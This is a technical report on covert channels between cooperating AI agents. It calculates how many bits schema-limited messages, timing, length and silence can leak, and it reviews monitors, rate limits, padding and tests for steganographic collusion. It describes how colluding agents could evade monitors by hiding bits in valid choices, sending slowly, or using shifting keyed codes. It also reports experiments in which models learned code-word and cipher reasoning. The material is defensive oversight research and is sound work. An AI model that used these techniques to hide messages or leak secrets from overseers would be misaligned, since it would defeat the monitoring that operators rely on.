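A single 300-character comment can carry about 1,960 bits, enough for seven copies of a 256-bit encryption key, so allowing only one such comment an hour would not protect the key. The gateway would have to limit a comment to 19 characters to keep it within 128 bits. A length limit would not further restrict the four-field supplier report, because every valid report is already short.

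A rate limit helps when the secret expires before all of it can leak. If the gateway would accept any of 15 reports on each offer, as in the example above, each report can carry 3.9 bits, and one report an hour comes to 94 bits a day. A company that replaces its 256-bit key every day leaves a thief at least 162 bits to guess. If the company keeps the key for a year, the hourly limit only postpones the leak, and the company also needs a limit on total volume.

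A per-task limit works only if the agent can't start a new task and get a fresh allowance. The safest approach is to attach the limit to the secret and count every message from any agent that has seen the secret.

### Sixty-six messages for a 256-bit key

Leakage adds up over a conversation, but an auditor has to add the right quantities. If Eₜ is message number t and S is the secret, then

I(S; E₁, …, Eₙ) = Σₜ I(S; Eₜ | E₁, …, Eₜ₋₁)

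Each term is the information a reader gains from one message after reading the earlier ones, so the designer can add up Tailor's limits for individual messages.

Measuring each message separately can underestimate the total leakage. Two reports can each reveal nothing alone but reveal a fact together, for example by whether they agree. The auditor would find no leakage in either report, although the receiver has learned one bit. Counting the contents the gateway would accept avoids this problem. If there are only 15, a message can add at most log₂ 15 bits, whatever came before it.

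The designer can therefore multiply the bits per report by the number of reports to find how much a sender could hide in total. At 3.907 bits per report, a 256-bit key takes 256 / 3.907 = 65.5 reports, so the sender needs 66. This is the sender's best case, in which all 15 contents are available for every report and the receiver makes no mistakes. If only six contents pass, as for an offer at the end of both scales, the key takes 100 reports.

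A cap of 65 reports would not protect the key, because after 60 reports the receiver has 234 bits of it and a computer can try the roughly three million possibilities that remain. The designer should instead decide how many bits of the key may leak and divide that number by the bits each report can carry. If at most 128 bits may leak, the cap is 128 / 3.907, rounded down to 32 reports.

| What the gateway does | Hidden bits per report | Reports needed to leak 256 bits | Most reports that keep the total within 128 bits |
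|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the schema only | 12.4 | 21 | 10 |
| Also checks the facts, leaving 15 contents | 3.9 | 66 | 32 |
| Recomputes the delivery time, leaving 3 | 1.6 | 162 | 80 |
| Leaves 2 contents | 1 | 256 | 128 |
| Leaves 1 content | 0 | no number is enough | no cap needed |

When the task fixes the number of messages, dividing the 128-bit total by that number gives the average each message may carry. If the task needs 200 reports, the average is 128 / 200 = 0.64 bits. A free choice between two contents carries a full bit, so the gateway has to allow only one possible content in some reports. It could allow two possible contents in 128 reports and one in the other 72, or all 15 in 32 reports and one in the other 168.

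No cap of this kind protects a yes-or-no secret, which a single report can reveal.

### A ledger of hidden bits

Real traffic rarely consists of identical reports. To handle a mixture, a gateway can subtract the number of bits each message could hide from an allowance that refills over time. Network engineers call this a leaky bucket. Metere's *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* describes a monitor that keeps a separate bucket for each destination and delays or cancels further suspicious messages when that bucket is empty.

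The usual rule for such a bucket has two steps. If the bucket holds at most C bits and refills at r bits an hour, the gateway first updates the balance:

available = min(C, balance + r × hours since the last update)

If a message's charge is no more than the available amount, the gateway delivers the message and subtracts the charge from that amount. Otherwise, it holds or rejects the message and subtracts nothing.

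Suppose C is 12 bits, r is 1 bit an hour, and the bucket starts full:

| Hour | Available | Message | Charge | Result | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Supplier report, 15 contents | 3.9 | Delivered | 8.1 |
| 1 | 9.1 | Supplier report, 15 contents | 3.9 | Delivered | 5.2 |
| 2 | 6.2 | Supplier report, 15 contents | 3.9 | Delivered | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | Supplier report, 15 contents | 3.9 | Held | 3.3 |
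| 4 | 4.3 | The held report | 3.9 | Delivered | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | Report with both values recomputed | 0 | Delivered | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 40 characters of encoded data | 240 | Rejected | 2.4 |

The bucket's size, C, restricts sudden bursts, which a limit on the average rate alone would allow. Over any T hours, the messages the bucket lets through can carry at most C + rT bits in their content, where r is the hourly refill rate. Over 30 days that is 12 + 720 = 732 bits, almost three times the 256-bit key. To keep the month's total within 128 bits, the designer would have to cut r to 0.16 bits an hour, enough for about one report a day with 15 possible contents. If a secret never expires, the refill rate has to be zero, so the bucket's size becomes the limit on the total.

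The ledger is only as accurate as the bit counts entered in it. Metere's scanner looks for text that resembles encoded data, and counts up to 6 bits per character for base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. He overestimates on purpose, so a legitimate attachment or a random identifier can use up the allowance. Underestimating is more serious between agents. A well-formed supplier report looks nothing like encoded data, so a scanner of this kind would probably count few or no bits for it. The gateway should enter the calculated 3.9 bits instead.

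Sharing a bucket among several senders creates a new hidden channel, because one agent can empty it and another can notice that its own messages are late. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, the security researcher Millen recalls first learning of hidden channels from a similar case, just after he had proved that a system obeyed its formal security model. A program with access to secrets could use up the disk quota, and a program without access could detect that the disk was full. Giving each sender-receiver pair its own bucket avoids the problem, provided that a second limit covers all the pairs together and agents can't invent new receivers to get more buckets.

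### What Metere's monitor does and doesn't measure

Metere works for Enclawed, which includes the monitor in its product of the same name, so he has a commercial interest in the results. He designed the monitor for everything an agent sends out, including posts, tool calls, images and sound, not specifically for messages between agents. Its text checks cover only the text of a message, so structured blocks and metadata need a separate checkpoint, which matters for agents that exchange data in fields.

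The monitor passes text through ten stages in a fixed order. Some detect suspicious content, some rewrite it, and the last stages control timing and volume. Metere measured residual capacity as the mutual information between the bits a test sender hid and the bits a test receiver recovered.

The monitor removed all of Metere's text signals when every stage enforced its rules, but in the default settings described earlier the average reduction was only 60%. The scanner flagged hidden blocks of base64 in every trial, but they still got through in full because the scanner and the stage that enforces the ledger start in log-only mode. The ledger therefore doesn't limit anything until the operator changes that setting. He chose this default to avoid blocking legitimate messages before the operator has seen what normal traffic looks like.

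None of the test senders signalled by choosing between different valid facts, so the results don't cover semantic choice. Metere also reports no separate test of whether the ledger keeps a sender within its allowance over a long period. His argument for the ledger is strongest where filtering can't remove all of the hidden signal. For example, rounding an image's brightness to 8 levels still lets each image carry 3 bits. A bucket that refills at 1 bit an hour would limit the sender to one such image every three hours once the initial balance is used up.

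### When a message arrives, how long it is, and whether it comes

A limit that counts only a message's content misses everything the receiver can learn without reading it, such as when it was sent. If an agent must send one report an hour but can choose the exact second, that choice among 3,600 moments can carry 11.8 bits, about three times as much as the choice among the report's 15 possible contents.

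Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system in which agents have no direct access to files or networks and must submit structured requests. They expect that agents could still signal through the timing of requests, the size of outputs, the decision whether to make a request at all, and the choice among legitimate contents. To reduce this signalling, they propose collecting requests into fixed time windows, sending output in fixed-size blocks, and limiting the rate. They don't claim that these measures would eliminate it. AgenticOS is only a design, and they report no measurements of how much signalling would remain.

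The gateway can use fixed time windows, collecting messages and releasing them only at set times. If it releases them every 15 minutes, an agent that sends one report an hour can choose among four release times, and that choice carries 2 bits. If it releases them once an hour, the timing carries no information as long as the agent always sends a report.

Releasing messages at fixed times delays them. A message ready at a random moment waits half an hour on average for an hourly release, so a job with five such handoffs takes two and a half hours longer on average. Shorter windows cause less delay but have to be long enough to hide how long the sender took. In Tailor's strictest mode, half of all messages took more than 27.5 seconds to prepare and 5% took more than 28.1 seconds. A 30-second window would hide most of that variation.

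**Padding.** If a free-text message can have any length from 0 to 300 characters, its length alone can carry 8.2 bits. Padding reduces this by adding filler so that messages come in only one or a few sizes. If messages can be up to 1,024 bytes long, rounding them up to multiples of 256 bytes leaves four possible sizes, which can carry 2 bits. Padding every message to 1,024 bytes leaves no information in the length, but makes a 94-byte report almost 11 times as large.

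Zhao and colleagues fill incomplete blocks with random data. The gateway has to supply this data, because a sender that supplied its own padding could hide information in it. Padding hides a message's length only from an outsider who watches encrypted traffic, since the receiving agent reads the message and sees where the real text ends. To guard against a colluding receiver, the designer has to treat length as part of the content, just as list lengths were counted for the schema.

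**Constant-rate sending.** Even with fixed windows, an agent can choose to send in some windows and stay silent in others. For the supplier report, silence adds a sixteenth option to the 15 possible contents. This raises the limit from 3.9 to 4 bits per window, so the agent can leak the 256-bit key in 64 windows instead of 66. Metere describes the choice between sending and not sending as one bit that always leaks, but the agent makes this choice in every window. Even if every message must be identical, it can leak up to 720 bits over 720 hourly windows.

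Constant-rate sending closes this gap by putting exactly one message into every window. When the agent has nothing to send, the gateway sends filler. Shorter delays require more frequent windows, which increases filler traffic. A window every minute cuts the average wait to 30 seconds, but if the agent has 24 real reports a day, more than 98% of the 1,440 daily messages are filler.

A colluding receiver can tell filler from a real report, so to hide an agent's silence, the gateway has to fill the empty window with a report the agent might have sent, such as the one the tie-break rule would pick. If the gateway also recomputes every value, the same report goes out whether or not the agent acts, and neither the content nor the silence conveys any information.

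Metere tested two of these measures. Rounding sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing signal intact, while pacing, which releases messages at a fixed interval, reduced it to zero. The pacing result applies only to an agent that sends fast enough to keep the queue full, because his rule sets only a minimum gap between messages. A slower agent can still leave longer gaps. Only filler messages would close them, and the monitor doesn't send filler by default. Adding a random delay to each message is less disruptive than pacing, but it only reduces the signal, by an amount that depends on the maximum delay. Metere makes pacing optional because people using an interactive agent would notice the wait.

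### Why the Pentagon's limits don't fit agents

The best-known numerical limits on hidden channels come from the US Defense Department, which published its criteria for secure computer systems in 1983 and made them a standard in 1985. One part of that standard, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three figures:

- **100 bits per second.** Anything faster counts as high. Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and the Department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could put it out.
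- **1 bit per second.** Slower channels are acceptable in most settings, because many of them are so deeply built into a system that reducing them would be expensive.
- **1 bit per ten seconds.** Above this rate, the system should be able to record the channel's use wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak.

Millen notes that the terminals in question were teletypes and that the figures were only guidelines. He also doubts that they protected what matters most, since even a channel limited to 1 bit per second could leak a 512-bit encryption key in less than nine minutes.

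The National Computer Security Center gave detailed advice in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written mainly by Virgil Gligor. The guide concedes that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were "not justified based on any specific policy" and argues that only a threat analysis could set them.

The Center gave two examples. In the first, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of farmland, each about 2 million bits. A hidden channel of 10,000 bits per second would take more than three minutes to leak one image, so an hour of leaking would expose less than 0.2% of the collection and give auditors a good chance of noticing. The Center considered that rate tolerable. In the second, a system creates 64-bit keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the Center suggested a limit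 of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before it had fully leaked.

The supplier agent's 94 bits a day come to about 0.001 bits per second. That is roughly a hundredth of the rate below which designers could ignore a channel under the 1985 guidance, and half the stricter limit for session keys, but it is still enough to leak a 256-bit key in under three days.

The old figures fit agents badly because they describe programs that run continuously on a shared machine and signal through side effects such as a full disk. Slowing such a channel reduces performance somewhat for every user, so the Department accepted a trade-off. Agents exchange a few messages, each with a lot of meaning, through a system built to carry them. For agents, bits per message and bits per task are more useful units than bits per second. The Center also relied on leaks taking long enough for auditors to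 notice, but an agent that picks the most damaging fact may need only one message to leak it.

Some of the Center's methods apply to AI agents better than its numbers do. It advised analysts to consider channels together, although the standard didn't require this. The same advice applies to an agent that can signal through content, timing and tool calls at once. The Center also recommended placing delays where honest programs would rarely trigger them. Some hidden channels work by triggering error messages, so a delay after each error slows the channel while ordinary work continues at full speed. Similarly, a gateway can make an agent wait after a rejected message, which barely slows honest agents if a grammar constraint keeps their messages valid.

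## Testing a restricted channel, and what tests have found

Counting the possible messages gives the most that a restricted channel could carry. To find out how much a particular pair of agents sends through it, or whether the gateway has a gap that the designer overlooked, a tester has to run the agents and try to recover a secret from their messages.

### Planting a known secret

The tester gives the sender a secret and then checks whether anyone can work it out from what the gateway delivers. For the test agent and the planner, the secret could be whether the payments module has an unpatched flaw. The procedure has six steps:

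1. **Set the secret at random.** For each trial, toss a coin to decide whether the module has a flaw, and tell only the test agent. The result must not affect the task. If flawed modules also failed more tests, honest reports would reveal the secret.
2. **Run the real task.** Let the agents work through the gateway for the full period in the specification. Record everything the receiver can observe, including timing, rejections and silence.
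3. **Use two kinds of sender.** An ordinary agent shows how much leaks by accident. An agent that the tester has told or trained to pass on the secret shows how much the restriction stops.
4. **Train decoders.** Give several decoders some of the transcripts with the secrets attached, then test them on transcripts they haven't seen. They could include a simple count of values, a statistical classifier and another language model.
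5. **Compare the scores with chance and with controls.**
6. **Repeat for each type of task.** Repeat the test as well when the company changes the model, the schema or the tools. Tailor treats even a change of model as a security-relevant change.

The controls check the test itself:

| Control | Expected score | What another score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Constant message: the gateway replaces every message with the same one | Chance | The secret leaks outside the content, for example through timing, or the test has a mistake |
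| Blind sender: nobody tells the sender the secret | Chance | The task itself reveals the secret, or test cases got into the training data |
| Open channel: the sender states the secret in free text | Almost always right | The sender or the decoder is too weak for a low score to mean anything |

*Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention* reports an experiment in which a language model learned to hide one bit in a message and read it back. When the model could see the bit while writing, it recovered the bit perfectly in all ten runs. In ten runs with a blind sender, which couldn't see the bit, it was right 55% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only two of the 184,756 ways to split the twenty results into two groups of ten separate them this completely, so chance would produce such a split about once in 92,000 attempts. Earlier runs had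 faulty code and controls, and the paper doesn't count them as evidence.

### What a decoder's score means

Tailor writes decoder advantage, the decoder's margin over always guessing the likeliest value, as

Adv = Pr[D(T) = S] − max over s of Pr[S = s]

where D(T) is the decoder's guess from the transcript T. If half the modules have a flaw and a decoder is right in 560 of 1,000 trials, its advantage is 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06. For a secret with six equally likely values, the baseline is 1/6.

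A message can change the odds without changing the best guess, as in the cancer example above, so the tester should also estimate mutual information. The simplest method is to count how often each secret S occurs with each guess G, treat the frequencies as probabilities, and calculate

I(S; G) = H(S) + H(G) − H(S, G)

This estimate tends to be too high, because in a small sample two unrelated quantities nearly always match slightly more or less often than expected, and the formula counts either deviation as information. The Miller–Madow correction adds (k − 1)/(2n) nats to each estimated entropy, where k is the number of different values that occurred and n is the number of trials. For a yes-or-no secret and a yes-or-no guess, this lowers the estimated mutual information by 1/(2n) nats, or about 0.72/n bits.

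With 100 trials, the correction is 0.0072 bits, about as much as a decoder recovers when it is right 55% of the time about a balanced secret. Without the correction, an empty channel could therefore look like one with a real advantage of 0.05. The correction grows with the number of possible values, and is about 0.08 bits with 16 secrets, 16 guesses and 2,000 trials. Metere's *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* uses this correction so that a few lucky matches don't count as capacity.

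Neither measure proves that a channel carries no hidden information. Turning a transcript into a guess can lose information but can't add any, so the corrected figure estimates a minimum for what the messages reveal, and a better decoder might recover more.

### How many trials a test needs

Small advantages take many trials to detect. Tailor gives a rough rule for a yes-or-no secret:

n = Θ(ln(1/α) / Δ²)

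Here Δ is the advantage to detect, α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and Θ means the rule is correct up to a constant factor. For Δ = 0.05 and α = 0.05, ln 20 is about 3.0 and Δ² is 0.0025, so the test needs on the order of 1,200 trials.

| Advantage to detect | Accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no secret | Trials, with the constant set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 75 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 300 |
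| 0.05 | 55% | 1,200 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 7,500 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 30,000 |

The number of trials needed depends on how sure the tester wants to be of catching a real leak. For an accuracy of 55%, a standard calculation gives about 620 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the leak and about 1,080 for a 95% chance, so 1,200 is a sensible figure to plan with.

The specification for the test agent allowed a decoder to be right at most 52% of the time after 30 days of hourly reports. One trial is therefore a month of 720 reports, and 7,500 trials would take 5.4 million reports. Simulating time would speed this up, but few companies would run that many trials. A more practical approach is to use trials to look for large leaks and counting or recomputation to rule out small ones.

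Trying many decoders and reporting the best one also produces false alarms. If a tester tries 20 independent decoders at the 5% level on an empty channel, the chance that at least one appears to work is 64%. Dividing α by 20 corrects for this but doubles the number of trials needed, to about 2,400. The tester can instead choose the best decoder on one set of transcripts and test only that decoder on a second set.

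### Tailor's comparison of message formats

Tailor ran the most direct comparison of message formats as part of evaluating his protocol, CLBC. He used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, alone and in combination. The tasks covered summarising, planning, negotiation, group decisions, tool use and a category he calls TEPS.

He compared six ways of handling messages. Among them, "sanitise" cleans up the text, "paraphrase" rewrites it, and "overseer" uses fixed rules to admit or block a message. "Audit-only" records messages without changing or stopping them.

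| Treatment | Mean decoder advantage | Mean utility | Exact task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 0.315 | 0.705 | 62.5% |
| Audit-only | 0.315 | 0.705 | 62.5% |
| Paraphrase | 0.241 | 0.704 | 59.7% |
| Sanitise | 0.181 | 0.800 | 74.8% |
| Overseer | 0.000 | 0.806 | 68.8% |
| Schema-only | 0.000 | 0.900 | 83.3% |

Paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the decoder's advantage, and sanitising removed less than half. The schema removed all of it and had the highest utility score. But Tailor's score combines task success with correct format and policy compliance, so a schema gains points just for making messages well formed.

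This table doesn't include the full protocol. Tailor concludes that narrow formats alone are not enough and that security depends on checks the sender can't bypass. The comparison can't support that conclusion because the schema alone already scores zero, so adding the other checks can't improve the result.

The results by type of task vary much more:

| Type of task | Decoder advantage | Trials needed to detect it, by the rule above |
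|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.024 | 5,300 |
| Group decisions | 0.036 | 2,350 |
| Tool use | 0.131 | 175 |
| TEPS | 0.256 | 46 |
| Planning | 0.345 | 25 |
| Negotiation | 0.345 | 25 |

Tailor doesn't give the number of trials, but every decoder score and success rate he lists by task is a multiple of 1/336 to four decimal places, which suggests about 336 results for each type of task. By his own rule, that is enough to detect an advantage of roughly 0.09. The scores for planning and negotiation are therefore too large to be chance, but those for summarising and group decisions can't be distinguished from zero.

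He also doesn't say which treatment produced the results by task. They can't come from the schema-only runs, which averaged 0.19 across the six task types, unless some other tasks scored well below zero. If they come from the full protocol, it leaked more in planning and negotiation than raw messages did on average.

Tailor also tested a sender that adapts. This attacker searched at least 15 signalling strategies over at least 60 training steps, and lost points for strategies that harmed the task or looked suspicious. Its highest decoder advantage was 0.05. It chose from families of strategies that Tailor had written in advance, so the result doesn't show what a capable model could devise for itself.

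A separate "strict" series used scripted, deterministic controls instead of the open-weight models. Decoder advantage was 0.0000 and estimated mutual information was 0.0636 bits. These runs check that the verifier enforces its rules, but the scripted controls had little of the freedom that a model has in real work.

### How far to trust the zero

The work is a single-author preprint, and both models date from 2024 and are far less capable than the agents companies use now. Tailor fixed his thresholds in advance and published his code, which makes the results easier to check. But the paper does not define the secret, how many values it could take, or the decoder. In the appendices, Tailor describes a colluding sender and receiver in general terms and warns that a different decoder could change the scores.

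Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The summary gives 78.5% as the lowest rate of exact success with open-weight models, but the average for tool use is 60.1%. An average can't be lower than the minimum of the same results, so the two figures must come from different runs, which Tailor doesn't identify.

A score of zero does not contradict his theorem about semantic choice, because the theorem concerns what colluding agents could send, while the score reflects what the tested senders did and what the decoders found.

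The senders may not have used their choices to encode the secret. An agent that nobody has told or trained to leak may well make choices unrelated to the secret, and then even a perfect decoder scores zero.

The tasks may also have determined the value of every field, leaving the agents nothing to choose. The high success rate of the schema-only runs is consistent with this. If so, the schema removed variation in wording that the decoders had picked up from the raw messages.

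The decoders may instead have missed a signal. A decoder learns a convention from labelled examples, so it needs enough examples and a convention that stays the same. If the agents share a secret key that changes the convention from one message to the next, a decoder without the key may perform no better than chance, however many transcripts it is trained on.

Besides the attacker's advantage of 0.05, Tailor reports a worst-case leakage estimate of 2.585 bits, which is log₂ 6, the most that a choice among six contents can carry. If the secret had six equally likely values and the decoder's errors were evenly spread, an advantage of 0.05 would amount to only about 0.012 bits. Tailor doesn't explain the difference. The larger figure may be how much the format allowed a message to carry, and the smaller one how much the decoder recovered. If so, a reviewer should go by the larger.

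### Comparing the receiver with a trusted reader

Using the actual receiver as a decoder avoids part of this problem, because the receiver can already interpret any convention it shares with the sender. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure steganography, the practice of hiding information inside ordinary-looking text. Its test compares the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't share the convention.

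Both models do the same task with and without the message. The gain is the improvement in their score when they have it, and the steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

Suppose the planner (the receiver) has to judge whether the payments module has a flaw. The test agent's reports raise the planner's accuracy from 50% to 80%, but raise a sentinel's only from 50% to 55%. The gap between their gains is 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. Dividing this by the planner's 30-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.83, so the sentinel can't use 83% of the value that the planner gets from the reports.

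This method doesn't require a sample of traffic known to be honest. It is also sensitive to the short, damaging facts that worry Schroeder de Witt. Anwar and colleagues point out that the gap can be large when a single bit changes a decision, but may be almost zero for a long hidden message that affects no decision.

One test of the measure used models that reason in private code words. The models tracked a coin through a series of flips, and the "message" was the model's written reasoning, so the same model was both sender and receiver. One version of the model learned four code words, another learned two of these, and a third learned none. With the four-word model as receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew no code words and 0.29 when it knew two. With the two-word sentinel, the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37.

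The choice of sentinel also affects the measured gap. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. The gaps were smaller with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with ones based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family can partly read each other's ciphers. A tester should therefore include a model from the sender's family among the sentinels. If a weak sentinel needs help with the task, it can gain more from an honest message than the receiver does, which makes the gap negative.

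Information can leak even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding a negative tone for applicants of one nationality and a positive tone for those of another. Seeing the summary helped both the receiver and the sentinel predict the loan decision, each with 88% accuracy. Because the sentinel could also read the signal, it didn't count as steganography under this measure. A company worried about leaks should therefore look at the receiver's gain as well as the gap.

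The method requires the tester to intercept a message, replay it to both models, and watch their decisions in a setting where a bad decision does no harm. It misses information that the receiver stores and uses after the test ends. The tester must also pick the right task, since a receiver that learns about the payments module may do no better on a question about delivery times. A receiver could also do badly on purpose if it suspects a test. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several sentinels and hiding their identities, so the receiver can't easily tell how badly it needs to do.

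All their experiments used free text, so they don't show how much a schema would reduce the gap.

### Two uses of paraphrasing

Paraphrasing is the usual alternative to a fixed format, since the gateway can rewrite a message without limiting what an agent may say. Paraphrasing changes the wording but is meant to keep the meaning, so an agent can still send a hidden signal through which valid content it chooses. This is consistent with the modest fall in Tailor's test, from 0.315 to 0.241, and with Mathew and colleagues' finding that hidden signals between models can survive paraphrasing.

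Anwar and colleagues used paraphrasing for a different purpose. They trained a small model to rewrite the four-word model's reasoning, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it whenever the rewrite changed the receiver's answer. The paraphraser could therefore succeed only by making the hidden content clear to the sentinel. The gap almost disappeared, and the receiver still gained as much as before. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for a small gap, didn't achieve this.

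This helps an overseer because a human or a monitor can then read what the agents are telling each other. It doesn't reduce a leak, because the receiver still gets the information unless a gateway reads the message and blocks it.

According to Anwar and colleagues, the company Anthropic has tested for hidden content in a model's reasoning by training one copy of the model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version, then treating a difference in performance as evidence of hidden content. They object that the test could miss a real signal, because the signal may survive the paraphrase or the copy may fail to learn the code. It could also produce a false signal, because paraphrasing may remove reasoning steps that contain no hidden content. A tester who compares a restricted format with paraphrased text faces the same difficulty and should measure task success alongside leakage.

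### Sending slowly to avoid detection

A monitor can also look for unusual patterns in traffic without trying to decode it. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, analyses how much it could catch. Let ε be the relative entropy between honest and colluding traffic, a measure of how far their statistics differ. If the monitor falsely accuses honest agents at a rate α, the share of colluding traffic it catches is at most

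α + √(ε/2)

With α at 1% and ε at 0.005 nats, the monitor catches at most 6%. Evidence accumulates across messages, so if each of 20 messages independently adds 0.005 nats, the limit rises to 23%. If the monitor sees only half of those messages, the limit is 17%.

A sender can therefore make hidden messages harder to detect by sending them more slowly. Suppose honest agents recommend "rerun" in nine reports out of ten and "ask a person" in the tenth, and either recommendation would be acceptable in every report. A sender that keeps to those proportions can hide up to 0.47 bits per report, and counting recommendations won't reveal it. To hide a full bit per report, the sender has to use both equally often, so "ask a person" would appear about 15 times in 30 reports instead of 3.

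The trade-off helps the defender only if honest agents are predictable. If they choose evenly between the two recommendations, a sender can use the full bit without changing the proportions. The company can make monitoring easier by instructing agents always to choose "rerun" when both are acceptable. Even where the gateway can't enforce this rule, it helps because a dishonest agent can no longer hide its signals in ordinary variation.

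Ghanem expects there to be a threshold rate below which hidden traffic is undetectable, and argues that tools that accept only structured, standardised inputs would leave less room for such traffic. He also states that giving agents more tools lowers this threshold. By his definition, more tools should raise it, because a sender with more places to conceal data can send it at a higher rate before it becomes detectable.

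Ghanem has not yet run the experiments, and he labels every number in his results tables as a placeholder. The limit on detection follows from established theory, but the threshold for real agents is unknown.

### The missing test of bandwidth limits

No published experiment appears to have tested bandwidth limits directly, by capping the length, rate or total number of messages between language-model agents at several different levels and measuring how much the agents collude at each.

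The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on ordinary cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best by hunting a stag together, but anyone who hunts the stag while another player hunts a hare gets nothing. Four different models never cooperated when they couldn't communicate. When each could first send a single word, the cooperation rate rose to 96.7%. For two pairs of models from the same families, it rose from 52.2% to 100%.

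Madmoun and Lahlou's result shows that agents can agree on a joint action even under a severe limit on message length, although the players had nothing to hide and the study didn't compare one word with longer messages. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses the same game and puts the word inside a fixed JSON format, but lets the agents choose any word.

In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that limiting the sender to three fixed messages did not stop models from coordinating on an action that a monitor would punish.

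The evidence on grammar constraints is indirect. Tailor reports that leakage fell as he added fixed rendering, a narrower message structure and full enforcement, but he didn't test token-by-token constraints separately. Metere tested canonical forms and paced sending, but with scripted signals rather than colluding models.

The missing test would be easy to design. The supplier agent could send up to 1, 8 or 32 reports, each with one of 15 acceptable contents. The secret would be a yes-or-no fact in one set of trials and a 128-bit key in another, with everything else unchanged. By the earlier calculation, the contents of the reports could leak at most 3.9, 31 and 125 bits of the key under the three caps, while the yes-or-no fact could leak under any of them.

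If the receiver recovered more information than these limits allow, the gateway would have a gap. If it recovered far less, the agents would not have used the channel's full capacity, and the tester would need to repeat the trials with more capable models before relying on the lower figure.

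## What the restrictions cost in task performance

The restrictions that limit hidden signals also limit what honest agents can tell each other. The supplier report has fields for the supplier, the rating, the stock and the delivery time. If an offer includes a 12% price rise on Friday, the reporting agent has no field for it, and the ordering agent may wait until Monday to order. The report still passes the gateway because every field is correct. Missing information of this kind probably explains why the bug-fixing agent described earlier succeeded about a third less often with a schema in place.

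A cap on message length can force an agent to leave out reasons and caveats. Suppose the goods are in stock only if a shipment clears customs. An agent limited to 19 characters can write "in stock" but has no room for the condition. A human reviewer who reads the short version can't tell whether the report is well founded or a guess.

A grammar constraint does the most harm when it excludes the right answer. If a test run crashed halfway and the schema allows only "passed" or "failed", the agent has to pick one, and the planner gets no sign that the agent was unsure.

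The mask can push a model towards a wrong answer even when it permits the right one. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, trace this to α, the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at each step. The mask distorts the model's probabilities by log(1/α). In the earlier four-token example, α was 0.4, so the distortion was 1.3 bits. If α is 0.01, the distortion is 6.6 bits. The distortions from each step add up over the message.

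In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give the answer in a single JSON field. The model would normally start in plain English, so it gave almost no probability to the opening bracket. The mask forced it to write the bracket, the quotation marks and the field name first. It then gave a probability of 0.46 to 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. When the model first wrote a draft without the mask, it gave the correct answer, 14, a probability of almost 1.

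*The Constraint Tax* calls the result "wrong answer, valid schema" and argues that small models are affected most, because they need to write out intermediate steps and the schema has no suitable place for them. Larger models also produce valid output with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

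### When structure helps agents cooperate

Structured messages can also improve teamwork. Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, a benchmark from October, compared free and structured messages in three tasks where each agent sees only part of the situation:

- **Reasoning.** Two agents each hold half of the evidence for a question. In the structured version, they mark each line as a request, a reply or a final answer.
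- **Scheduling.** Five agents with private calendars look for a 20-minute meeting slot. In the structured version, they name broad periods, propose exact slots and then vote, all in JSON.
- **Game.** Four to eight agents collect resources on a grid and deliver them to warehouses. A structured message has three lines. STATE gives the sender's position, load, goal and next action. OBS gives one observation backed by evidence, and MSG is one short sentence in the model's own words.

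The table compares versions that differ only in the message protocol. The Scheduling and Game agents had a memory in both versions, and the Game agents also decided whether to send a message and to whom.

| Task | Models | Change in score, out of 100 | Change in message tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5 | up 0.8 to 7.4 points | down 45% to 73% |
| Scheduling | 4 | up 23.5 to 40 points | from down 48% to up 67% |
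| Game | 4 | up 1.1 to 2.3 points | down 20% to 46% |

In one scheduling case, structure helped the agents agree. With free text, four members accepted a slot on day 4 from 08:00 to 08:20, but the fifth only repeated the time. The agent leading the discussion treated the slot as undecided, and the group ran out of rounds. With the structured protocol and the same calendars, each member voted 1 or 0 on a numbered list of 15 slots, and all five agreed on the day 4 slot in the third round.

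The gains can't all be credited to the format, because the structured Reasoning prompt also told agents to ask for missing evidence and the Scheduling protocol added a voting procedure. The savings also depend on what is counted. When Chu and colleagues included everything the Game agents generated while deciding on and writing messages, the saving fell to 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and less than 1% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

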